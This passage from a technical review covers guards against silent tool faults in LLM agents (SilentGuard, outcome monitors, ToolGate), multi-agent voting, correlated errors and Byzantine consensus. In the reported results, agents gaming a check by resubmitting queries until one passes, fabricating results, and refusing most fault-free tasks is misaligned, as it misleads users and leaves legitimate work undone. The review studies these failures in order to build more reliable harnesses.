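| SilentGuard | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.7 | 84.9 |

Neither permission nor enforcement helped much without evidence. A judge that saw only the request and the reply had no grounds to object, so blocking on its verdict left 70.8% of answers wrong. When the same judge also saw the extra counts, it flagged 82.4% of the faulted runs. But when its verdict was only advice, agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those runs.

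The agents sometimes noticed the problem but still answered wrongly. After warnings from an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. Permission to abstain accounted for most of the reduction in wrong answers, but its effect varied widely between models. When agents were warned and allowed to abstain, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. With SilentGuard, no model's share exceeded 3.7%.

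SilentGuard's 1.7% is more fairly compared with the 18.2% for a warning with permission, because SilentGuard's messages also tell the agent that it may answer "cannot be determined". The paper's abstract instead compares it with the 70.1% after a warning alone and concludes that enforcement is the key, which overstates the effect of enforcement. The drop from 18.2% to 1.7% is still large, and it comes from the models that made little use of the permission.

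Removing the failed count from the agent's view also matters. In a variant where the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left failed ones visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong overall, and 24.8% were wrong for the worst model. About half of the wrong answers came from agents that kept sending new queries until a different query passed, then reported its count.

### Three GPT-5.6 models

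The team later ran three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on the same tasks.

| Model | No guard: wrong (%) | Warning: wrong (%) | Warning and permission: wrong (%) | SilentGuard: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 | 1.4 |

Sol hardly needs enforcement once it has evidence and permission, but Terra and Luna still do. An agent that copied the API's reply to the right query would have been wrong in 80.6% of faulted runs. Without a guard, Sol was wrong in 89.4%, so in some runs it must have given a wrong count when the right query would have returned a correct one.

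Warnings also made the three models solve fewer fault-free tasks. On average, they solved 92.1% without a guard, 78.7% with warnings and permission, and 98.1% with SilentGuard. When the models had to run the consistency check themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulted runs but solved 20.4% of the fault-free tasks, apparently because they refused most of them. These runs took place on an internal platform at the biotechnology company Genentech, where the researchers work or had internships. The company does not release the logs, so outsiders cannot look for the reasons.

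### Checking parameter names on live APIs

In another test, agents used nine of the public APIs to answer counting questions, working from documentation in which the team had changed one filter name. The seven open models gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without a guard and in 21.3% with SilentGuard, while their correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%. For the GPT-5.6 models, wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

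The count identity contributed nothing to this improvement. A much simpler check, which rejects any parameter not on the API's published list, did equally well on its own, with 21.0% wrong and 70.8% correct. Its rejection lists the allowed names, so the agent can usually correct the query, as agents could in SilentProbe once the schema listed the accepted values.

Another check changes a filter's value and withholds the count if the result stays the same. Used alone, it left slightly fewer wrong answers (17.8%), but correct answers reached only 25.7%, because an agent that learns a filter has no effect still does not know the filter's correct name.

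Most of the remaining errors came from four services, including NCBI, where the filter goes inside the search text and a list of parameter names does not cover its syntax. With SilentGuard, agents were wrong in 29% to 57% of runs on these four services and in at most 6% on each of the other five.

Checking names also fails when a valid name has the wrong value. The team gave agents a valid iNaturalist date filter with the wrong date format, which the service silently ignores. With the name check alone, every answer was wrong. With SilentGuard, 20.0% of answers were wrong and only 2.9% were correct, and most of the rest said the count could not be determined.

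### Correct counts that SilentGuard withholds

SilentGuard's main drawback is that agents rarely give an answer while a fault lasts. On AgentOrchBench, it reduced the share of correct answers in faulted runs from 16.4% to 2.4%, and 95.8% of those runs ended without a count.

Agents with a faulty API were sometimes right. The published figures suggest that nearly all of the correct answers that were withheld came from one fault, in which the API ignores the word "not". The agent's query for tumor samples that passed contains no "not", so the API correctly returns 30. When the harness runs a query for tumor samples that did not pass, the API again returns 30 instead of 90. The two counts add up to 60 instead of 120, so the harness withholds the correct count of 30.

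If the identity fails, at least one of the three replies is therefore wrong, but the failure doesn't show which one. The check can rightly be called "exact" as a test of the relation between the counts, but a user might take the word to mean that every withheld count was false.

Whether answering fewer tasks is acceptable depends on how often faults occur and how much harm a wrong answer does. Dip and colleagues estimate that if faults occurred in a quarter of runs, unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. Agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong.

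The team also calculated a break-even point for runs with faults. SilentGuard reduces wrong counts by 72.3 percentage points and correct ones by 14.0 points, so it is worth using if the harm from a wrong count is more than 14.0 / 72.3, or about 0.2, times the benefit of a correct one. The break-even point is higher for lists of records. On fault types not used in designing the method, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct ones fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. The harm from a wrong list therefore has to be more than about 1.9 times the benefit of a correct one.

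The guard adds moderate overhead. Faulted runs with the guard averaged 18.9 seconds, compared with 9.2 without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), but they required no calls to a second model.

### Faults that keep the counts consistent

The 1.7% applies to the kind of fault the check was designed to catch. After fixing the method, the team wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct counts fell from 38.9% to 19.0%. The harness withheld 79 wrong counts and 43 correct ones.

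All 53 wrong counts that passed the check came from faults that kept the identity true. In one such fault, the API matches word stems, so a search for one term also finds records with related words. Every record still either matches or does not, so the counts add up.

An API can also return false counts that pass the check. Suppose it reports that 60 tumor samples passed and 60 did not, when only 30 passed. The two counts still add up to the correct total of 120. The team built such an API, which they call a consistent lie, and the full check caught only 2.8% of its false counts. When an API's false replies all agree with each other, only an independent source can expose them.

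Missing records pose a similar problem for lists. The harness can find a record that does not belong in a list, but it can detect that the API omitted one only if the API's reported total, or a separate count, includes the missing record.

### Blind retry and auto-repair

Blind retry, a cheaper alternative, sends every call twice and uses the second reply. On the ToolMaze tasks where only the first call to a tool returns bad data, agents completed 60.4% with blind retry and 47.6% with SilentGuard. The team had predicted similar rates. SilentGuard repeats a call only after a check fails, so it misses bad replies that look normal, while blind retry replaces them all.

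If the fault persists, a blind retry gets a second reply as bad as the first. Blind retry left 74.4% of answers wrong on AgentOrchBench and 89.5% on the live APIs, practically the same as no guard. It is also dangerous when a call performs an action. In ToolMaze, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

Auto-repair tries to recover the correct count instead of withholding the wrong one. It recalculates the count by another route, as one might get 30 by subtracting 90 from 120, and marks the result as verified if that route passes its own check. It worked well on the faults the team designed it for, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong.

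On the six new fault types, auto-repair returned 79 correct counts and 102 wrong ones, and marked 49 of the wrong ones as verified. The other route uses the same faulty service, so a false count can pass its check. Most of the 49 came from a fault in which part of the database does not answer in time. In the 36 tasks with this fault, the API's count was right in 16 without any guard and in 2 after auto-repair. Users also have less reason to look for a mistake in a count marked "verified" than in an unmarked one.

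### A visible stop in place of a false value

In distributed computing terms, SilentGuard turns a value fault into a visible stop. The agent receives something close to a refusal. In RetryRealistic, agents were much less likely to fabricate a result after a refusal than after partial data. Schlichting and Schneider had the same aim for their fail-stop processor.

Schneider later described a design that needs less hardware. To survive k failures, it runs the same program on k + 1 separate processors, or two for a single failure. The program can affect other machines only by writing to a shared store, which compares the write requests from all the copies. The store makes the change only if the requests are identical. Otherwise, it rejects the change, orders the copies to halt and sets a marker that other machines can read. The store itself must keep giving correct answers after a failure, so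 a majority of its copies must remain intact. That requires 2k + 1 copies of the store, or three for a single failure.

Like the store, SilentGuard's harness sits between a component that may be faulty and everyone who might act on its output. A warning falls short of fail-stop behaviour because they can still see the wrong value.

Schneider's design compares copies that run on separate hardware and fail independently, so a false value gets through only if all k + 1 of them fail. SilentGuard compares one API's replies to several questions, and a single fault can distort all of them consistently. But SilentGuard needs no second copy of the service, which an outside customer could not set up anyway.

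Schneider's numbers also help to explain why auto-repair is unreliable. When two copies disagree, the store can detect a failure but cannot tell which copy is right. Correcting the output would take a majority among three copies. The count identity likewise shows only that some reply is wrong, so auto-repair does not have enough evidence to correct it.

The API itself continues to answer other customers. *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems* (Sabel and Marzullo, 1994) addresses a related problem with crashes. True fail-stop behaviour is impossible in an asynchronous system, but the paper shows how to build a substitute that no process inside the system can distinguish from it. SilentGuard provides a looser substitute, which lets the agent act as if the API had refused the request, whatever the API is really doing.

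### Warnings that name another tool

Withholding a value protects the user but does not complete the task. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) focuses on recovery. Its software learns rules, called contracts, from normal runs. For example, a price is always above zero, or a reply always repeats the order number from the request. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result visible and adds a note that names the rule and lists other tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore the note.

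The test used 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults and four models, two DeepSeek V4 and two Qwen 3.7. The notes raised the number of completed runs from 35 to 90 out of 320 (10.9% to 28.1%). A fifth model, MiniMax M3, went from 5 to 20 completed tasks out of 80.

The benefit came from the list of tools. In a further test, notes without the list were no better than no notes, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Naming the broken rule made no measurable difference, although the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Similarly, in AgentOrchBench, a warning that also named other tools left 37.2% of answers wrong, compared with 70.1% for a plain warning. Agents seem to need a next step along with the warning, either another tool to try or permission to stop.

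On AgentOrchBench, Outcome Monitors left 72.2% of answers wrong. An inflated count is still a positive whole number in the right field, so it broke a learned rule in only 3.5% of faulted runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah found a similar limit when they derived eight fault types from Wu's catalog of incidents and had the faults written by someone who had not seen the rules. The monitor detected about 46% of the faults. It caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. The notes did not raise the completion rate in this test, where agents finished about two-thirds of the tasks without them.

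Notes can also mislead. In 114 pairs of runs without faults, five tasks succeeded only with the monitor and five failed only with it, so agents completed 74 tasks with or without it.

### Contracts that block results

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, enforce rules both before and after each call. They use the notation of Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving that programs are correct:

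{P} t {Q}

P is a precondition that must be true before the agent may call tool t, and Q is a postcondition that the result must meet. ToolGate keeps a separate record of trusted facts. For a refund tool, P might require a confirmed order number in that record. If P is false, the call does not run. If the result does not meet Q, ToolGate discards it and leaves the record unchanged.

With GPT-5.2, the full system completed an average of 57.0% of tasks in three areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark built on real tool servers. It completed 52.5% without preconditions, which check calls, and 46.2% without postconditions, which check results. The postconditions therefore mattered more, even though they rejected 11.8% of all calls, compared with 17.6% for the preconditions.

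More than half of the rejected results were empty. Some of those may have been correct because the true answer was "none", and Liu and colleagues do not report how many rejections were mistaken. A postcondition that tests one result for type, range and meaning would also accept a wrong count if it were plausible. The figures need some caution, too, because the paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a way of evaluating when models should refuse to use a tool, which its experiments do not measure.

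### Rerouting after a visible failure

Once a fault is visible, ordinary code can look for a way around it. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) represents tools as points in a network, assigns a weight to each connection, and uses an algorithm to find the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. If the payment company Stripe fails, the router sets the weight of every connection to it to infinity and recalculates, which may send a refund through Razorpay, another payment company. If no route is left, the router calls the language model to choose a lesser goal or escalates the case.

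Bholani compared the router with two alternatives in 19 scenarios. The router and an agent that consulted the model at every step both handled all 19 correctly, but the router made 9 model calls and the agent made 123. A fixed workflow with backup steps failed silently in 3 scenarios. In one of these, email and text messages were both down, so the customer got a refund but no notice of it, and the workflow reported success. The tools and the model were simulated, and no tool returned incorrect data.

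The router reacts only to errors, refused connections and timeouts, so a false "refunded $80" would not make it reroute. For reads, a check like SilentGuard's could give the router a failure to react to by withholding the result and marking the tool as failed.

Rerouting payments creates a risk that the scenarios do not cover. If Stripe makes the refund but the network loses the confirmation, a second refund through Razorpay brings the customer's total to $160. An idempotency key does not prevent this, because Razorpay has no record of a key that the harness sent to Stripe. The router would first have to check with Stripe whether it made the refund, which may not be possible during an outage.

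## Voting among several agents

A consistency check such as SilentGuard's can show that some reply is wrong, but correcting it takes replication, which means giving the same request to several copies of a component and passing on the answer that most of them give. Engineers say that the vote masks the fault, because users never receive the wrong answer. Replication is easy to try with language models, since a harness can send the same question to three agents.

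### How many copies a vote needs

Suppose up to f agents may be wrong at the same time, and a trusted voter, such as a few lines of ordinary code, counts one answer from each agent. In the worst case, all f faulty agents give the same wrong answer, so it takes f + 1 correct agents to outvote them, or 2f + 1 agents in total. Masking one wrong answer therefore takes three agents. If two report a refund of $80 and one reports $800, the voter returns $80.

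If copies can fail only by crashing, f + 1 are enough to tolerate f failures. A crashed copy gives no answer, so the voter can use any answer it receives.

Without a trusted voter, the copies have to agree among themselves, and a faulty copy may tell each of the others something different. With only three Byzantine generals, a loyal lieutenant who receives conflicting messages cannot tell who is lying. Adding a fourth general solves the problem, because each of the three lieutenants can tell the other two what order he received from the commander and then follow the majority of his three messages.

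- If one lieutenant is the traitor and the commander orders an attack, each loyal lieutenant has "attack" from the commander, "attack" from the other loyal lieutenant, and perhaps "retreat" from the traitor. Both attack.
- If the commander is the traitor, he may order two lieutenants to attack and the third to retreat. All three lieutenants are loyal and truthfully repeat their orders, so they end up with the same three messages and make the same decision.

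With unsigned messages, more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. Fewer are enough if the commander signs his orders, because a lieutenant then cannot change them undetected.

Practical protocols get the same number from quorums. A quorum is the number of participants whose agreement is enough for a decision. Since f of the n participants may be silent, a protocol cannot wait for more than n − f of them. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members, and these shared members stop the groups from making different decisions. If participants can only crash, one shared member is enough, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If up to f of the shared members may lie, at least f + 1 are needed, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

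| Task | Copies needed for f faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Get an answer although some copies crash | f + 1 | 2 |
| Outvote wrong answers, with a trusted voter | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Agree without a trusted voter, if copies can only crash | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Agree without a trusted voter, if copies may send conflicting unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 |

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply voting to office work. Their starting point is that small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 steps without an error only 36.6% of the time. Their system, developed at the company Lyzr, therefore holds a vote on every step:

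1. A planner divides the task into small steps, each with one correct result.
2. Five agents carry out each step in parallel, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash.
3. Software groups the answers by meaning and counts the answers in each group.
4. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a language model chooses the best answer in it. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of 13.

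If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five are wrong is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps for the version with up to 13 agents. That rate is the target of Six Sigma, a quality-control method from manufacturing.

The paper justifies using 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1 by treating model errors as crash faults, on the grounds that the errors are not attempts to defeat the vote. But a wrong answer is a value fault, and a voter can't ignore it as it would a missing answer. Paxos and Raft, the crash-tolerant protocols that the paper cites, also use 2f + 1 machines, but only so that any two majorities share a machine. They would copy a wrong value to every machine.

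The number is still right, but for a different reason. Software collects and counts the agents' answers, so the agents do not negotiate with each other. With a trusted voter, 2f + 1 copies can outvote f wrong answers even if the faulty copies are malicious. The design therefore works only if the voter is reliable, which is uncertain when a language model makes the final choice, and if no more than f agents are ever wrong together.

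The reported error rates are not evidence on that second question, because they were calculated by assuming independence rather than by counting errors. Patel and colleagues describe tests on invoices, support tickets and contracts, but they explain in an appendix that the rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". Showing by experiment that the true rate is below 3.4 per million, with 95% confidence, would take about 880,000 steps without an error.

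The calculation also has mistakes. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, so 3.4 per million is the target, not the result. The system also doesn't always use 13 agents. If three of the first five give the same wrong answer, they make up 60% of the votes, and the system accepts that answer at once. If wrong agents always agree, as the formula assumes, this happens in about 1,160 steps per million.

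The case studies better show what voting can do. When five agents checked an invoice for $47,832.15, one added up a column incorrectly and the others outvoted it. The system then found an overcharge of $234.18. Voting works well against an isolated slip like this, but Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when a task is ambiguous or needs knowledge that none of the agents has.

### When voters make the same mistake

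Suppose three voters are each wrong 10% of the time, and always with the same wrong answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

3(0.1)²(0.9) + (0.1)³ = 2.8% of cases

Now suppose a shared cause produces half of each voter's errors. In 5% of cases, all three are wrong together. In the other 95%, each is wrong independently with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and at least two are wrong about 0.8% of the time. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of all cases. If the errors always coincide, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single voter.

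Adding voters can remove only the independent errors. Even with a hundred voters, the shared cause would make the majority wrong in 5% of cases.

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of agents that use the same model, and about 0.08 for different model families. (A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 that they always coincide.) In their model of correlated errors, all agents share one outcome with probability ρ and err independently otherwise:

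error rate = (1 − ρ) × independent error rate + ρ × p

Here p is the error rate of one agent. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the headline figure. The paper's conclusion that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99 comes from an algebra mistake. By the same formula, 11 agents miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 agents could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

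### Programs written independently

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other, and the programs vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by having 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 tests, each program ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

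In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to each write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

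Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

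Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first average, and the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The groups that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the 419 on which the worst groups failed, because voting had removed the unusual errors but not the common one.

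None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them alone would have been more reliable than the average group of three. The experimenters knew this only because they had a reference program to compare them with.

A larger study found that voting achieves less than half of the improvement expected if programs failed independently. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve mostly older models write programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30%. Varying the prompts, including asking for unconventional solutions, made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size,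 where a backup would be most useful.

### Correlated errors between language models

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to factual questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but if this trend continues, a vote will catch a smaller share of them.

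Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures are based on the size and direction of errors in probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.08 reported by Patel and colleagues, which is based on right and wrong answers. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a low correlation on one kind of task will hold on another.

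A vote can even be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Unequal ability probably contributed as well, because a simple vote gives the weakest model's answer the same weight as the strongest's.

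Choosing models for their differences makes majority votes slightly more accurate. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers compress together as computer files. Answers with a similar structure compress better, and models with such answers tended to share more errors. They used answers to open-ended prompts to pick groups of five from 38 models, then tested the groups on ten unrelated benchmarks. Majority votes in the most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 in groups of equal ability. They suggest the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little.

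### Counting answers in free text

A voter must determine which answers match before it can count them. This is simple in classical replication because correct copies of a deterministic program produce identical output. But two agents can both be right and write the same amount differently, for example as "$5M" and "$5,000,000".

The Six Sigma Agent converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose embeddings are at least 85% similar. This can split up answers that mean the same thing, so that a correct majority may be lost, or combine answers that mean different things and create a false majority. For example, "the refund was issued" and "the refund was not issued" differ by only one word and may be grouped together. The paper's error formula does not include either mistake.

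For many steps, a simpler solution is for the harness to require each agent to fill in fixed fields, such as an order number, an amount and a currency, which ordinary code can compare exactly. This does not work for an explanation or a plan, where correct answers may have little in common.

When agents choose an action, they should vote on the proposed call, and the harness should then carry out the winning call once. If five agents each issue an $80 refund and the harness compares their reports afterward, the customer has already received $400. Schneider's fail-stop design also puts the vote before the action.

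### Agents that have to agree by themselves

Some designs have no central voter, and the agents exchange messages until they agree. The limit of 3f + 1 applies to these designs, but having enough agents does not ensure that they will succeed.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a number. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Most failed runs reached the round limit without agreeing. Qwen3-14B's success rate was also lower, 59.1% instead of 75.4%, when its instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, although all were honest.

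If all the agents are honest, ordinary code could solve the problem in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) shows that code also helps when some agents are malicious. Fifteen honest agents, all using the small model Llama-3.2-3B, had to agree on a number while other agents tried to prevent agreement. The researchers added a filter from the 1980s, which removes the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees the rest. With two malicious agents, the group agreed in 1 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it.

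The malicious agents always proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer attacker could propose values within the honest range. Both experiments used small models, so they do not show how well the strongest current models reach agreement. The experiments also tested only whether agents agree, and a group can agree on a false answer.

### A protocol for filtering other agents' answers

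*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) extends the filter to questions with a correct answer. Its fault model has two kinds of Byzantine agent. Faulty agents follow the protocol but give wrong answers, for example because their model is weak. Adversarial agents may do anything, including sending different messages to different neighbours (the agents they are directly connected to). Each reliable agent may have at most F Byzantine neighbours.

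In the protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1. It then repeats these steps for a set number of rounds:

1. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own.

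The agent that receives an answer scores it, so a malicious agent cannot score its own answer. An earlier method, CP-WBFT, relied on the confidence each sender reported.

Lee and colleagues prove two properties for networks with enough connections, meaning that in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent has F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. First, a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scores lower than every answer from the reliable agents. Second, the filtering never splits the network into parts that cannot influence each other. Neither property guarantees that the agents will agree or that their answers will be correct, and the protocol keeps a convincing false answer if a model gives it a high score.

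These weaker guarantees explain why the tests could use seven agents with F = 3. Full Byzantine agreement with three traitors would need ten.

The table gives the accuracy of the strong agents before and after six rounds, in networks where every agent was connected to every other. The first three tests had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. The last had four strong agents and three adversaries.

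| Test | Strong model | With CP-WBFT (%) | With SAC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85 → 17 | 83 → 82 |
| AIME 2025, contest mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT-25, contest mathematics | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

SAC clearly resists this attack better than CP-WBFT, but the attack favours SAC. The adversaries sent answers to unrelated questions and claimed complete confidence in them. Such answers are easy to detect by reading them, but they defeat a method that trusts reported confidence. The adversaries also did not send conflicting messages to different agents, so the tests leave out the behaviour that makes Byzantine faults hardest to tolerate.

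A plain vote would have been a more demanding comparison. On HMMT-25, all four strong agents had every answer right before they exchanged any messages. Each agent could see all seven answers, so it could have taken the majority answer and been right every time. Six rounds of discussion instead lowered the strong agents' accuracy to 93%. Discussion also took 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a vote, because SAC makes n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds.

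The discussion did help in other tests. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the strong agents, which used Qwen3-4B, improved from 68% to 72%, and the weak agents improved from 42% to 55%. Lee and colleagues did not test agents that use tools.

### Teams of agents as distributed systems

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, examine how closely teams of agents resemble networked computers. They identify four properties that the two share: each member sees only its own part of the situation, members communicate by messages, they work at the same time, and any of them can fail.

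The comparison makes good predictions about dividing work. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speedup from s workers when a share p of the work can proceed in parallel:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of workers can at most double the speed. The researchers gave programming tasks to teams of up to five agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. As Amdahl's law predicts, teams gained most on tasks with many independent parts. When agents had to divide the work among themselves, they overwrote each other's files and started on parts whose prerequisites were missing. These teams were typically slower than one agent, with a median speedup of 0.88. Teams with assigned tasks reached 1.36.

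The comparison is weaker for faults. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that agents communicate in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous, whereas computers use exact protocols. Classical theory also usually assumes well-defined types of failure, while a language model may misunderstand a request in ways that are hard to classify. The paper leaves redundancy and voting to future work.

The paper uses "independence" to mean that each agent has its own limited view of the task, but voting requires statistical independence, where one agent's error does not make another's more likely. Agents with separate contexts can still share a model, a specification and a data source.

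### Several agents and one faulty tool

When tools fail silently, the most serious problem with voting is that the agents share a data source. If five agents read the truncated revenue table from Kaynar and colleagues' example and add correctly, all five will report the same wrong total. Because the vote is unanimous, a user may trust the result more than a single agent's answer.

Suppose three agents use the same tool, which returns a false value for 5% of requests, and each agent misreads about 5.3% of the correct replies. Each agent is then wrong 10% of the time, and their majority is wrong in about 5.8% of cases. More agents or better models can reduce the misreadings, but the error rate will not fall below 5% as long as they all use that tool. If each agent instead read a separate source with the same error rate, and the sources failed independently, the majority would be wrong in 2.8%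 of cases.

Separate sources help only if one fault cannot affect them all. The shop's payment records and the bank's statement are fairly independent because different organizations produce them, and the bank can show whether the money left the account. A single fault can affect two price services that buy their data from one supplier, or two tools that call the same API. Several copies of a database protect against a broken disk, but they will all store a wrong amount if the program writes one.

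With two sources, the harness can detect a conflict but cannot settle it by majority vote. A third source can break the tie, but it is often better to decide in advance which record has authority. For example, if two of the shop's own screens show a refund and the bank's record does not, the bank's record should prevail.

A refund may take days to appear on a bank statement, so the harness has to wait until both records should be complete before comparing them. Until then, the agent can tell the customer that the shop has requested the refund but the bank has not yet confirmed it.
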